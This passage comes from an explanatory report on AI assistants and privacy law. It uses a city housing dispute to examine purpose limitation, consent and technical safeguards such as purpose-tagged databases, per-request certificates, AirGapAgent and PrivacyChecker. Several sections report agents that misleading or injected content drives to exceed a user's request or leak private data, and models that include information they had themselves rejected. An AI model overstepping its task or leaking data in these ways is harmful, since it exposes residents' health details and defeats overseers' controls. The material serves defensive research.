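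The city would not solve this by giving the assistant a purpose broad enough for everything, such as "to help the user", because the purpose of a tool is different from the purpose of the data. The AEPD notes that an organisation can use one agent in several different kinds of processing. Whatever the city writes in the assistant's instructions, the health visitor still collected the notes for health care. The phrase "to help the user" also doesn't limit anything, because every request from an officer is a request for help. If the city gave residents the same phrase as its reason for collecting their data, it would be hard to call the purpose "specified".

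An assistant's memory can also lead it to use data for a new purpose. Suppose the assistant helps the health visitor rebook an appointment and saves a note that Dana has asthma and prefers mornings. Three weeks later, a housing officer asks about the mould, and the assistant retrieves the note because it mentions Dana's asthma. The officer has no login for the health database, but the note is stored outside it and does not include the reason the city collected the information.

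The Digi case is a useful precedent, although it did not involve AI. Digi kept a test database after it had finished with it, and a hacker with no malicious intent later got in and told the company. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a company may not keep such a database for longer than the tests and corrections require. By the same reasoning, the assistant may have been entitled to note Dana's asthma while rebooking the visit, but the city would need another reason to keep the note after that.

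### What the regulators ask for

The AEPD deals with this problem in the most detail. It sorts an agent's working memory by purpose. Some information serves the whole organisation, such as the city's opening hours. Other information belongs to one kind of processing, such as the procedure for repairs, or to one case, such as Dana's mould. The agent may also remember a user's preferences, for instance that an officer likes short summaries. An organisation can put all of this in a single store and let the agent decide what to use, or it can divide the store by kind of processing, case and user. The AEPD accepts arrangements in between, but it wants organisations to separate at least the different kinds of processing. In its example, a user supplies a password for one purpose, and the agent should not be able to access it when a task with another purpose requires a password.

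This separation would have kept the note about Dana's asthma out of the mould dispute. But an assistant that cannot carry anything from one department to another loses part of its appeal. And when a request belongs to two kinds of processing at once, such as finding a dry flat for an ill tenant, someone still has to decide which compartments the assistant may open.

The AEPD says an agent should store only the minimum it needs to operate. It suggests measures such as strict retention periods and switching memory off. It is similarly cautious about logs. If a city keeps a log to audit its staff and later uses it to train a language model, it is using everything in the log for a new purpose. The AEPD also expects organisations to design memory so that people can see, correct and erase the data about them, which is difficult if that data is spread across hundreds of saved notes.

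The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, because each stage involves different data. The city would have to specify separate purposes for testing the assistant on old repair requests, answering new ones, and keeping logs. The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful in future, and that storage limits also apply to the new personal information that agents infer and generate.

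Unlike the GDPR, these documents are not law. The Spanish guide explains how the regulator thinks existing law applies to agents. The British report looks at future developments and says nobody yet knows which technical measures will let an agent do its job while keeping its use of data appropriate. The ICO plans to set out its expectations in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A later section examines software designed to enforce purpose limits.

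### Whether the rule can survive general-purpose AI

One criticism of purpose limitation is that it blocks useful work. Some of the people the ICO consulted said that agents could do much less without enough data and tools, and some favoured wide access from the start because context improves an agent's results. Part of the appeal of a general assistant is that it might notice things nobody thought to look for. For example, it might discover from health visitors' notes, which were not taken to find leaks, that six children with asthma live along the same leaking pipe.

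The other complaint is that the rule is a formality, because an organisation can describe its purposes so broadly that any later use fits. There is some support for this in the United States, where federal agencies declare their own "routine uses" by publishing notices, and critics have complained since the 1970s that agencies stretch the term.

Defenders of purpose limitation answer that little else prevents an organisation from reusing everything it holds. *KI*, a September 2026 statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, predicts that the member states' plans would let AI companies use personal data gathered over decades almost without restriction, including data about people who were never their customers. The group is objecting most directly to the new legal basis. Its prediction assumes that the remaining safeguards will achieve little, though Rudl reports that people would keep a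 right to object. But if companies can easily obtain a legal basis, purpose limitation becomes a more important limit on reuse, so the group's warning also supports keeping the rule strong.

The leaking pipe example supports the critics less than it appears to. The city could count asthma cases by building as a statistical exercise, with safeguards, and send a plumber without letting a housing officer read any child's notes. The rule does prevent the city from giving the assistant every record in case something turns up. That is a real loss, because the city may miss problems that nobody there thinks to ask about.

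The objection that purpose limitation is a mere formality is stronger. Suppose the city tells residents it collects health-visit notes "to provide services to residents". It could then count deciding a housing dispute as a service. A regulator could reject the wording as too vague, but only after a complaint or an inspection. Even then, the log would record when the assistant opened Dana's notes but not why, unless the city had made the assistant record that too. These problems are a good reason to write narrower purposes and log them, but not to abandon the rule, since the same city would be no more careful without it.

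One can test the defenders' claim by removing purpose limitation from the mould dispute and keeping the other rules. The city has a legal basis, because managing public housing is one of its public tasks. The assistant satisfies minimisation if it extracts only the relevant sentence about laundry. The data stays secure, because the officer is an authorised employee and nothing leaves the city. The city could also try to invoke the legal-claims exception to the special protection for health data. National rules on medical secrecy might still protect the health visitor's notes, but similar rules seldom cover complaint files. The officer could therefore have the assistant search years of neighbours' complaints for any hint that Dana had gone away and left the flat unheated.

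## Consent: what it can authorise and whose it must be

In the mould dispute, the city could avoid the compatibility test by asking Dana whether her housing officer may read the health visitor's notes. If she agrees, the officer can use them for a purpose the health visitor never had in mind. The law is strict about what counts as consent because consent can authorise new uses like this.

### What makes consent valid

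In moral philosophy, consent changes what other people may do. Dana has a claim on her health visitor, who owes her a duty to keep the notes confidential. When Dana lets the officer read them, she waives that claim, and an act that would have wronged her no longer does. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes consent as a gateway to something that would otherwise be protected. Much of the modern idea comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have held that a patient's consent counts only if the patient can decide, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily.

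Article 4(11) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". Article 7 adds that people may withdraw consent at any time, that withdrawing must be as easy as consenting, and that the controller must be able to prove the person agreed. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary by the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, treats consent as invalid if it lacks any of the four qualities in the definition.

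Suppose the city sends Dana a form with a box, already ticked, beside the words "I agree to the use of my information to improve services". Leaving the box ticked would not be unambiguous consent, because Dana has to do something to signal agreement. The consent would not be specific either. The EDPB rejects "improving user experience" as too vague and wants a separate choice for each purpose. For her consent to be informed, Dana would also need to know who the controller is, what kind of data it will use and that she can withdraw her consent. Health data requires explicit consent, such as a signed statement or a clear yes in a recorded phone call.

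Many organisations that meet the other conditions for consent break the rule that it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a music festival that breaches Article 7 by letting ticket buyers accept marketing with one click but making them ring a call centre during office hours to stop it.

### Why a city can seldom rely on consent

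Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warns in *Conditions for Valid Consent* against treating it as the best or default choice, since the GDPR does not rank the six. The city does not need Dana's consent to work out her rent or send a plumber, because it can rely on its contract with her or its public tasks. Asking anyway would mislead her, because she would reasonably think that refusing would stop the processing. The EDPB calls it fundamentally unfair to present processing as based on consent while relying on another basis. An organisation that finds the consent it obtained was invalid also cannot switch to another basis afterwards.

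Residents' consent also usually means little because the city has so much power over them. According to a GDPR recital, consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance between a person and the data controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. Dana's city decides whether she gets a repair or a refund and, ultimately, whether she gets a home. If she thinks that refusing will count against her, her consent is not free, even if the officer never meant to threaten her.

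The EDPB gives examples of exceptions. In one, a municipality offers residents an email list about roadworks. In another, a landowner needs permits from two authorities, which ask whether they may merge her files to save her some paperwork. Consent can be valid in both cases because people who refuse lose only a convenience. If the landowner refuses, the authorities still process her permit applications separately.

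The city could try to imitate this by promising Dana that, if she keeps her notes private, a surveyor will inspect the flat and the officer will base the decision only on the surveyor's report. That would help, but Dana might still suspect that refusing would make her look as though she had something to hide, so her consent would be doubtful at best. Even if it were valid, the other rules would still apply, and the assistant would have to leave her depression out of a dispute about mould.

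### Other people's letters

The most common mistake about consent and AI assistants concerns whose consent it is. Suppose Dana buys an assistant of her own and connects it to her private mailbox, where her sister Maria has written to her about a miscarriage. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Dana connected the mailbox and agreed that the assistant could use everything in it.
2. The mailbox holds messages from Maria about Maria's health.
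3. Therefore the assistant may use Maria's information.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion also requires that Dana's agreement count as Maria's, which it does not. The GDPR defines consent as a person's agreement to the processing of data relating to them. The philosophical account gives the same result, since Dana cannot waive Maria's claim. Maria chose to tell her sister, but she did not thereby agree to whatever Dana's software may do with the information.

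Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hold that an authorised agent exercises an entitlement its user already has and acquires no new one. They use this to argue that websites should normally admit an agent if they would admit its user. By the same principle, Dana may have an assistant read Maria's letter, since Dana may read it herself. But connecting the mailbox gives the assistant no right over the letter that Dana lacked.

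Dana has fairly wide freedom that doesn't depend on consent, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. According to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, these can include correspondence and keeping addresses. Dana can therefore ask the assistant to find the letter, summarise it, draft a reply or remind her to ring Maria next week. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* explains that the exemption ends if anyone uses the data for professional or commercial activity or makes it public. Dana would lose it if she quoted the letter on a public blog.

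The exemption does not cover the company that sells the assistant, because under the same recital the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. If the company wants to keep Maria's letter and train its next model on it, it needs its own legal basis, and the box Dana ticked does not count as Maria's consent. An officer's work mailbox at the city is not exempt either. The city can often use what residents write there to carry out its public tasks, but an officer clicking "connect" does not give it any further permission.

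Household use can be lawful and still wrong. If Dana's assistant mentioned the miscarriage in a family newsletter, it would breach the norm under which Maria told Dana about it, even if the GDPR allowed it. Maria would also have trouble objecting, since she may never learn that an assistant was involved. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, partly to see what the agents offer affected people other than the user. One clearly showed a way to contest an agent's action, two a way to repair the damage, and 40 how the agent used its tools. Developers may have safeguards they don't publish, but Maria can't use a complaints procedure if she has no way to find it.

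### What agents add

Agents complicate even a person's consent to the use of their own data. A user usually grants an agent permission at the start, before anyone knows which steps the task will take. Pistilli and Trevelin call a related difficulty the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor lets a company use recordings for audiobooks, and the actor's synthetic voice could then be used to deliver hate speech or financial advice. They are writing about systems that generate content, but the same problem arises when a records assistant draws inferences. If Dana lets it use her repair history, she is unlikely to foresee that the dates could reveal when she was in hospital.

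The EDPB holds that a new purpose needs new consent unless another legal basis fits, and that the original consent lapses if the processing changes considerably. An agent that followed this strictly might interrupt its user dozens of times a day. Jenkins and colleagues point to cookie banners, which have led people to click without reading. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) recalls building a system at a consumer technology company that recorded exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

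It would be better to ask rarely and at the right moment. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user normally wants and ask only before departing from that, and that for sensitive decisions it could require the user to prove their identity as well as say yes. They leave open where to set the threshold. Shi and DiFranzo would place checks before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user. For the city, asking Dana one question before the assistant opens her health notes would do more good than asking her forty about her postal address.

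Consent also weakens as agents pass information along. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives its user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to the next. The first restaurant keeps the address and the user gets nothing for it. Longer chains are worse. Dana, for example, might let the city tell its repair contractor about her asthma so that the workers avoid harsh chemicals. The contractor's agent could then tell a scheduling agent, which tells a supplier of mould treatments, which adds Dana to a list of customers with breathing problems.

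According to the EDPB, a request for consent must name every controller that intends to rely on it, though it need not name processors. The supplier became a controller when it decided to build its own list, and Dana's consent does not cover it because the request did not name it. But the scheduling agent may have chosen that supplier from a dozen others after Dana agreed, so nobody could have named it in the request. The rule protects her only if the agents deal solely with parties named in the original request, or stop and ask before going beyond them.

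A withdrawal of consent must reach everyone in the same chain. If Dana withdraws hers, what the city has already done with her data remains lawful, but it must stop using the data, and must delete it unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that other agents may keep acting as though she still agreed, and that recipients may have stored copies. The city can delete a note from its own assistant's memory, but it can recall the other copies only if it kept a record of who received them.

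Copies in a model's weights are the hardest to remove. Pistilli and Trevelin observe that training data continues to influence a model after the person withdraws, and that removing its influence may require retraining the model. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" to reduce the cost. One method, SISA, divides the training data into separate portions, so that developers can remove one person's data by retraining only the part of the system that learned from it. This becomes expensive at scale, and it doesn't remove text the model has already produced. The city has a simpler option. Its assistant retrieves records from databases when it needs them, so the city can avoid the need for unlearning by not training the model on Dana's file.

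### Three proposed remedies

Kadaboina's remedy is to make agents read the terms that people skip. A service publishes its rules in machine-readable form, with an identifier for each clause. Before using the service, an agent must record whether it understands and accepts every clause. Before each action, it must record which clause it checked, what it decided and why. Kadaboina calls this record of each action proof of adherence, in contrast to the usual proof of acceptance, which shows only that someone agreed to a whole document at a certain time. In a demonstration, a marketing agent sent a data-analysis agent two requests. The system blocked the one labelled behavioural profiling, which the rules forbade, and allowed the one labelled statistical analysis.

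These records would help an auditor learn why the city's assistant opened Dana's notes. But "proof" is a strong word for records that an agent writes about itself. Kadaboina acknowledges that the scheme assumes good faith, and that an agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it. An agent could presumably also label its profiling as statistics. More importantly for Dana, the service that the agent calls sets the terms, so a flawless record could show that the assistant obeyed the health database's rules even though Dana had never agreed to them. The scheme would reflect her wishes only if someone wrote them into the terms.

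*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an assistant that would answer routine consent requests on the data subject's behalf, using a profile of their attitudes to privacy. For someone unconcerned about privacy, it might accept analytics cookies on news sites, while for someone strict it would reject all third-party tracking. It would refer risky or unclear requests to the user, explain its decisions and let the user overrule them.

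Such an assistant could spare people many cookie banners, but its acceptances may not be valid consent. Freiberger recognises this difficulty by describing the assistant as decision support and not a legal proxy. A profile showing that Dana usually shares health information with doctors is evidence of what she might say to a housing officer, but she has not said it. Automatic refusals are much safer, since an organisation doesn't need valid consent to leave someone's data alone. The profile also creates a risk because it describes what the user worries about, so Freiberger wants it stored on the user's device.

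Neither remedy helps Maria, whom nobody asked. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose to include people like her through "consent assemblies". Organisers would invite a large random sample of the public and select perhaps 30 to 200 people who reflect the public's make-up. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, deliberate, and then accept a use of data, reject it or attach conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest acting only on recommendations that at least 75% of members support. In one of their invented cases, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs from several websites. The assembly includes people who never used the sites but might appear in the photographs, and it rejects the start-up's request.

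Nobody has tested the idea, and the refusal comes from a story that Kyi and colleagues wrote to illustrate it. Existing citizens' assemblies suggest that ordinary people can handle complicated questions and often reach broad agreement. The minority is a harder problem. If 80% of an assembly agrees that housing officers may read health notes, Dana may be in the other 20%, and strangers can't waive her claim any more than she can waive Maria's. Kyi and colleagues propose separate assemblies for groups with particular vulnerabilities, and they accept that the GDPR might need a new legal basis for collective decisions. That seems right, because such an assembly is closer to a small legislature than to a person giving consent. It could be a good way to set the city's general rules, but those rules would still bind people who disagreed with them.

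### Whether consent can carry the weight

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that the problem is the concept of consent itself. Consent works when a patient agrees to a known operation by a known surgeon on a known date, but with AI systems the uses, the parties and the duration are all open. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a free choice now reduces a person's choices later. Someone who agrees to share financial records may enable a lender's software to classify them as a bad risk. Dana might share her notes to get a quicker repair, and later find that the city's software ranks her as a costly tenant. On this view, asking people to consent mostly makes them responsible for risks they had no way to judge.

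The reply is that without consent, Dana has no say at all. Every other legal basis lets someone else decide, whether a legislature, the city or a company weighing its own interests against hers. Kyi and colleagues think the present system has failed, but they still regard asking people as an effective way to give them control. The criticism is most convincing against broad, permanent permissions, and much less convincing when a named person asks a narrow question about one use.

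The researcher who wants Dana's file could ask such a question. If the study only needs average repair times, consent works poorly. Many tenants would not reply, those who did might not be typical, and the research rules described earlier allow the city to reuse the data without asking, given a legal basis and safeguards. If the researcher needs Dana's named file, including her health notes, the city should ask her. In an EDPB example, a hospital phones patients who had volunteered for a list of possible research participants and records each one agreeing to the use of their dental data for a single project.

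Better still, the city could forward the researcher's letter and let Dana answer the researcher directly, so that her landlord never learns if she refuses. If she agrees, the city would have to confirm this with her, because a message saying "Dana has consented" could be forged. Her consent would cover only that study. It would not cover the neighbours named in the complaints, so the assistant would have to remove their details before sending anything. If she withdrew her consent a year later, the researcher would have to stop using her file, but any averages already published would still include her data.

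## Building access and purpose rules into the system around the model

Norms, purposes and consent help determine what the assistant should do with Dana's file, but a language model may still break the rules even when its instructions contain all of them. The city can instead put some of the rules into ordinary software between the model and the records. That software can block a query regardless of what led the model to write it.

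Most organisations begin with role-based access control, in which an administrator sets permissions for each role, such as housing officer, and employees get the permissions of their role. Attribute-based access control adds conditions about the person and the record. A condition limiting clerks to their own region's files would have kept the Toronto employee out of Peel's.

Roles are too broad for the mould dispute. Dana's officer allocates flats, orders repairs and decides disputes. Each task needs different records, but the officer has only one role. An agent's login is even broader, because it has to cover everything any user might ask for. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, point out that such permissions define what a program may ever do, rather than what it should do for the current request. If the assistant can export every rent account for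 the finance team's yearly request, it can also do so when an officer asks for one phone number.

### Purposes attached to the records

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) argued that databases should be responsible for the privacy of the data they manage, much as the Hippocratic oath commits doctors to protecting their patients' privacy. The design was to follow ten principles, including purpose specification, consent, limited collection and limited use, according to eWeek's *IBM at Work on Hippocratic Database*. As *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the database tags data with its allowed purposes at collection and filters every query against those tags.

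Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arranged the purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. A small tree for Dana's city might look like this:

- City services
  - Housing
    - Allocating flats
    - Repairs
    - Disputes
  - Health care

Each field carries a set A of allowed purposes and a set P of prohibited ones, and each query declares one purpose. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. If "below" and "above" both include the purpose itself, ∪ means "together with" and − means "leaving out", the rule is:

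permitted purposes = below(A) − (below(P) ∪ above(P))

Suppose the city labels four fields in Dana's file. One contains the health visitor's recommendation of a dry ground-floor flat. The city stores this recommendation separately from the notes it is based on.

| Field | Allowed | Prohibited | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | City services | None | All six |
| Rent ledger | Disputes | None | Disputes |
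| Recommendation | Health care, Housing | Disputes | Health care, Allocating flats, Repairs |
| Visit notes | Health care | None | Health care |

The recommendation takes the most work. Its allowed purposes expand to health care, housing, allocating flats, repairs and disputes. The prohibition on disputes also covers housing and city services, which lie above it. Removing those leaves three purposes. The database can now answer each query:

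| Declared purpose | Fields returned |
|---|---|
| Repairs or Allocating flats | Address, recommendation |
| Disputes | Address, rent ledger |
| Health care | Address, recommendation, visit notes |
| Housing or City services | Address |

An officer who declares "disputes" never receives the remark about drying laundry, and one who declares the broader purpose "housing" receives even less, because a housing query might be used in a dispute. This discourages vague purposes, since one such as "to help the user" would be at the top of the tree and return only an address.

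Someone at the city has to apply the legal test, decide which uses are compatible, and write the labels. The database then applies that decision every time. The tree also sets only an upper limit on what a requester may see. Khanzadeh and colleagues observe that an access rule returns everything within that limit, even if the task needs less. They propose sending a short answer with pointers to its sources, and releasing the original documents only after the person who holds them approves. So far this design has no test results.

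### When the declared purpose is false

An officer deciding Dana's claim could declare "repairs" as the purpose to get the recommendation. Byun and Li's system checks whether a person's role entitles them to declare a given purpose, but this officer also handles repairs, so the check would pass. An agent that writes its own queries would also choose its own purposes. The city could avoid that by taking the purpose from the case the officer has open, though this still depends on someone opening the right case.

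Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, asked what it means to act for a purpose at all. Their answer is that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. They model the setting as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a situation in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. Each step earns a score r for how far it satisfies the purpose, and a number γ between 0 and 1 makes later scores count for less. The value of a plan is its expected total:

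E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose fixing Dana's mould is worth 10 points, no other action is worth any, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An officer who reads the surveyor's report and then orders the repair scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. An officer who reads the health visitor's notes before the report scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the same repair. Reading the notes is therefore not part of the best plan for a repair, and an auditor who sees in the log that an officer read them has reason to doubt the stated purpose. The result could change if the notes affected the repair, for example if Dana's asthma ruled out a certain chemical.

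The method gives auditors a definition they can compute, but it requires a model of the work that includes everything that could make a record useful. It may also flag an honest officer who worked inefficiently. It can't detect an officer who follows the best plan for repairs, remembers the recommendation and uses it in the dispute a week later.

### Limiting what reaches the model

Zhu and Wang address the problem of broad logins with a certificate that lasts for one request. A program called a gateway stands between the agent and the records. It uses the user's message to determine which kinds of action the certificate allows, which records it covers and when it expires. "What does Dana Reyes owe?" might allow the agent to read one rent account for the next few minutes. The gateway hides every tool the certificate does not cover, then checks each call the agent makes against the certificate.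 The certificate can only narrow the login's permissions, and text in a retrieved document can't add to it. If a job has several steps, such as finding duplicate records and deleting the one the user picks, the gateway issues a separate certificate for each step.

The gateway refuses a call that doesn't fit, or asks the user to clarify. If a call fits but is risky, it becomes a draft for a person to approve. Zhu and Wang ran three language models through 34 invented tasks, three times each. In 198 of the trials, the request was ambiguous or something in the task pushed the agent to exceed it. The gateway accepted 40 drafts that exceeded the request and carried out none of them. The certificates only partly explain this result. In a separate test with scripted agents, the underlying system carried out no unsafe action even without certificates, because it already turned risky actions into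 drafts.

The system was also barely usable. None of the 108 harmless trials finished without review, and only 36 produced a draft that a person could approve. Most failures were malformed calls written by the models. The certificates were also weakened because models often could not identify exactly which records a request covered. In another test, they identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time but the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. When Zhu and Wang rescored the trials with strict limits on records and amounts, the number of bad drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of useful ones fell from 36 to 15.

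A certificate may still let the agent read more of a file than the task needs. To prevent this, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. After the user describes the task, one model, the minimiser, goes through the user's data field by field and copies out whatever is appropriate to share for that task. The other model talks to the outside party and sees only this copy of the user's data. If the outside party asks for something else, the request can go back to the user, who decides whether to allow it. The minimiser never reads the outside party's messages, so they cannot affect what it selects.

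The researchers tested AirGapAgent on 20 fictional people, each with 26 fields of data, and on eight tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. They measured privacy as the share of inappropriate fields the agent withheld and usefulness as the share of appropriate ones it provided. In an easier version of the test, when outsiders asked plain questions, a single Gemini Ultra model scored 94.4% for privacy and 98.9% for usefulness, while AirGapAgent scored 97.2% and 88.7%. When the outsiders' messages misrepresented the situation, the single model's privacy score fell to 45.2%, while AirGapAgent's was 96.7%. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent raised the privacy score under misleading messages from 31.4% to 86.8%.

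Newer models may be harder to mislead, but the separation would still help with models that are easily misled. The separation needs a clear description of the task. When the minimiser had only a broad area, such as health, instead of a particular appointment, average privacy under plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The labels are also open to dispute. Gemini Ultra produced them, and it labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter.

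AirGapAgent suits a personal assistant better than the city's assistant. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that whoever sets the task is trustworthy. If Dana's former partner poses as Dana and asks for the file, the minimiser will select the fields that the impostor's task calls for. The minimiser also has to read the whole file to select them, and reading it already counts as processing, so the city would need purpose labels on the records as well.

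### Following the data after it leaves the record

Information-flow control continues to restrict data after access control has let a program open it. As Lahjouji and Colaco describe it, each value carries a label, the label spreads to anything computed from that value, and a policy sets where labelled values may go. A summary based on Dana's visit notes would carry the notes' label, and software could block it from being sent to the housing office. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can add only one advanced safeguard, because no other mechanism in their survey addresses both leaks from combined answers and inferences that build up over a session.

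Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, put such rules into the database. Their system, FlowGuard, rewrites each query so that it also checks which stored rows contributed to each row of the answer. One example policy removes any row of a public report that is based on data from fewer than three people. If the researcher asked for average repair times by building, a building with two tenants would drop out of the results. Role-based permissions can't express this rule, because the researcher is allowed to use the table and only some combinations of its rows are a problem. Another policy removes results that draw on unchecked text, so that hidden instructions, such as those in a product description, never reach the agent.

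Summers and colleagues measured FlowGuard's speed but not leaks. On a standard set of database queries, its checks added almost no time in most cases. But FlowGuard works only inside the database, and labels are harder to track once the rows reach a language model. Any sentence the model writes might draw on anything it has read, so a cautious system has to give the whole reply the strictest label on anything the model has read. It may then block a harmless answer because the model read one sensitive note.

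*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this drawback by fixing in advance what the result may contain. It distinguishes the information an agent needs as evidence from the information the agent may keep or pass on. To learn whether a message is a meeting reminder, an agent may have to read all of it, but it needs to keep only "yes" or "no".

Their system starts with a small language model, which reads the user's request but none of the records and proposes which facts the task needs. Conventional software then turns the proposal into a short program and rejects it if it is malformed. Only the program's first steps may read records, and each must produce a result of a declared type, such as a count or a date. Later steps can combine those results. Only the program's declared outputs can go into the agent's memory, summaries or messages to other agents.

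Suppose the repairs team asks which flats in Dana's building need priority on health grounds. If the city permits this use, the program can read the visit notes and output "yes" or "no" for each flat. A tenant with asthma and a tenant with heart disease would get the same entry. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this property, called noninterference. If two sets of records give the same results at every reading step that feeds an output of the program, the agent stores the same facts from both.

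In a test on 1,200 office and phone tasks, agents with no safeguard kept out all unauthorised content in 24.7% of cases and retained what the task needed in 80.5%. Purpose IR raised these figures to 99.6% and 83.3%. Fides, an earlier information-flow system, kept out all unauthorised content in 99.1% of cases but retained what the task needed in only 55.9%. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 situations in which an agent has read private material and must act, Purpose IR raised the share of private actions from 62.5% to 86.6%, while the share of helpful ones fell from 98.8% to 90.1%. With Fides, 95.9% of actions were private, but only 37.3% were helpful.

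Noninterference guarantees that the agent follows the program, but not that the program matches the request. On 300 more complicated requests, the small model and the compiler produced the intended program for 194, and using a much larger model raised that to 288. Privacy held in all 300 cases with either model, so the mistakes only made the agent less useful.

### Judging each flow before the message goes out

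*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrivacyChecker, which applies contextual integrity to an agent's outgoing messages. Before writing a message, the agent's model lists every information flow the message would involve, with the five parameters of each. It then decides yes or no on whether to allow each flow, gives a short reason, and leaves the rejected flows out of the message. If Dana's officer asked for her file, the list might include her rent ledger, which the model should allow, and her visit notes, which it should reject. The operator can add its own guidelines.

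Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the PrivacyLens cases and compared the results with those of the same models under a general instruction to be discreet. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leak rate before | Leak rate after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
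| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports live tests of OpenAI's o3 working with tools such as Gmail and Notion. The leak rate fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in workflows with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in workflows with three.

PrivacyChecker is easy to add because it needs no retraining, but it can't enforce a rule independently of the model, which lists the information flows, judges them and writes the message. Wang and colleagues examined all 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had listed the flow and wrongly approved it. In 11, it had correctly rejected the flow but included the information anyway. It missed the flow in three, and the other four came from unreliable scoring. Microsoft says developers can also install the checker as a separate tool that runs before the agent acts. If that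 tool could block messages containing anything the model had rejected, it might prevent failures like those 11, but it would still let through information the model had wrongly approved.

### A minimum rule for the whole arrangement

The AEPD offers a simpler test called the "Rule of 2", which began as a security rule for web browsers in 2021. Under this rule, an agent needs a safeguard if it combines unchecked input, access to sensitive information and the power to act automatically. The city's assistant would combine all three if it read emails from the public, opened residents' files and sent replies automatically.

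The city could remove any one of the three. It could have a clerk approve each reply and any other action that changes something, including what the assistant saves to memory. It could restrict the assistant to input whose integrity and security the city can guarantee, but that would exclude the complaints in the city's files as well as emails, because residents wrote both. Or it could give the assistant no access to personal data and let it answer the public automatically about matters such as bin collections.

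The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum that covers only cybersecurity. An agent could comply with it and still rely on an outdated record, read far more of a file than it needs, or make an automated decision that data protection law restricts. Automation bias may also make the clerk's approval a weaker safeguard.

### What rules around the model cannot do

Software can enforce a norm only after someone has stated it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys enforcement mechanisms and lists what each depends on. Written rules have to match the restriction people intended, information-flow systems need accurate labels, and a monitor covers only the routes that pass through it.

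Suppose Dana's new housing officer is her cousin. The officer has the right role, the purpose is genuinely repairs, and the certificate covers only the records the job needs. A considerate clerk would hand the case to a colleague, but the database doesn't record family relationships. The city could require officers to declare their relatives once someone noticed the problem, but by then the cousin may have read Dana's file. Such cases are a reason to change the model as well as the system around it.

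Free text poses a different difficulty, because health information can turn up anywhere in it, while an address is always in the address column. If a neighbour complains that Dana's bins overflowed "while she was in hospital", the sentence is labelled as a complaint, and an officer handling a dispute may be entitled to read it. To prevent that, a person or a program would have to label the file sentence by sentence, and both make mistakes. Bagdasarian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents data already separated into fields, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Chen and colleagues tried Presidio, Microsoft's software for removing identifying details from data, on their 1,200 tasks, and it raised the privacy score only from 24.7% to 26.0%. The test was difficult for Presidio because what counted as unauthorised depended on the task, and Presidio looks for details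 such as names and phone numbers whatever the task is.

These rules also can't fully control what someone infers from data they are allowed to see. In one of Bagdasarian and colleagues' tests with misleading messages, the minimiser removed gender from the data in 73% of the cases where sharing it was inappropriate, but the agent withheld it in only 39% of its free-text answers. They note that an agent can guess gender from an email address.

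Statistics have the same weakness. Suppose the average repair time for Dana and three neighbours is 10 days, and the average for the three neighbours alone is 8. Both figures satisfy the rule that at least three people must contribute. But anyone who has both can work out that Dana's repair took 4 × 10 − 3 × 8 = 16 days. Khanzadeh and colleagues accept a similar limit in their design, which controls what information leaves the record holder and treats later inference as a separate risk. The plumber can infer that someone in Dana's flat is probably ill even from the list of priority repairs, which contains no diagnosis.

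## What goes wrong when someone asks for a personal file

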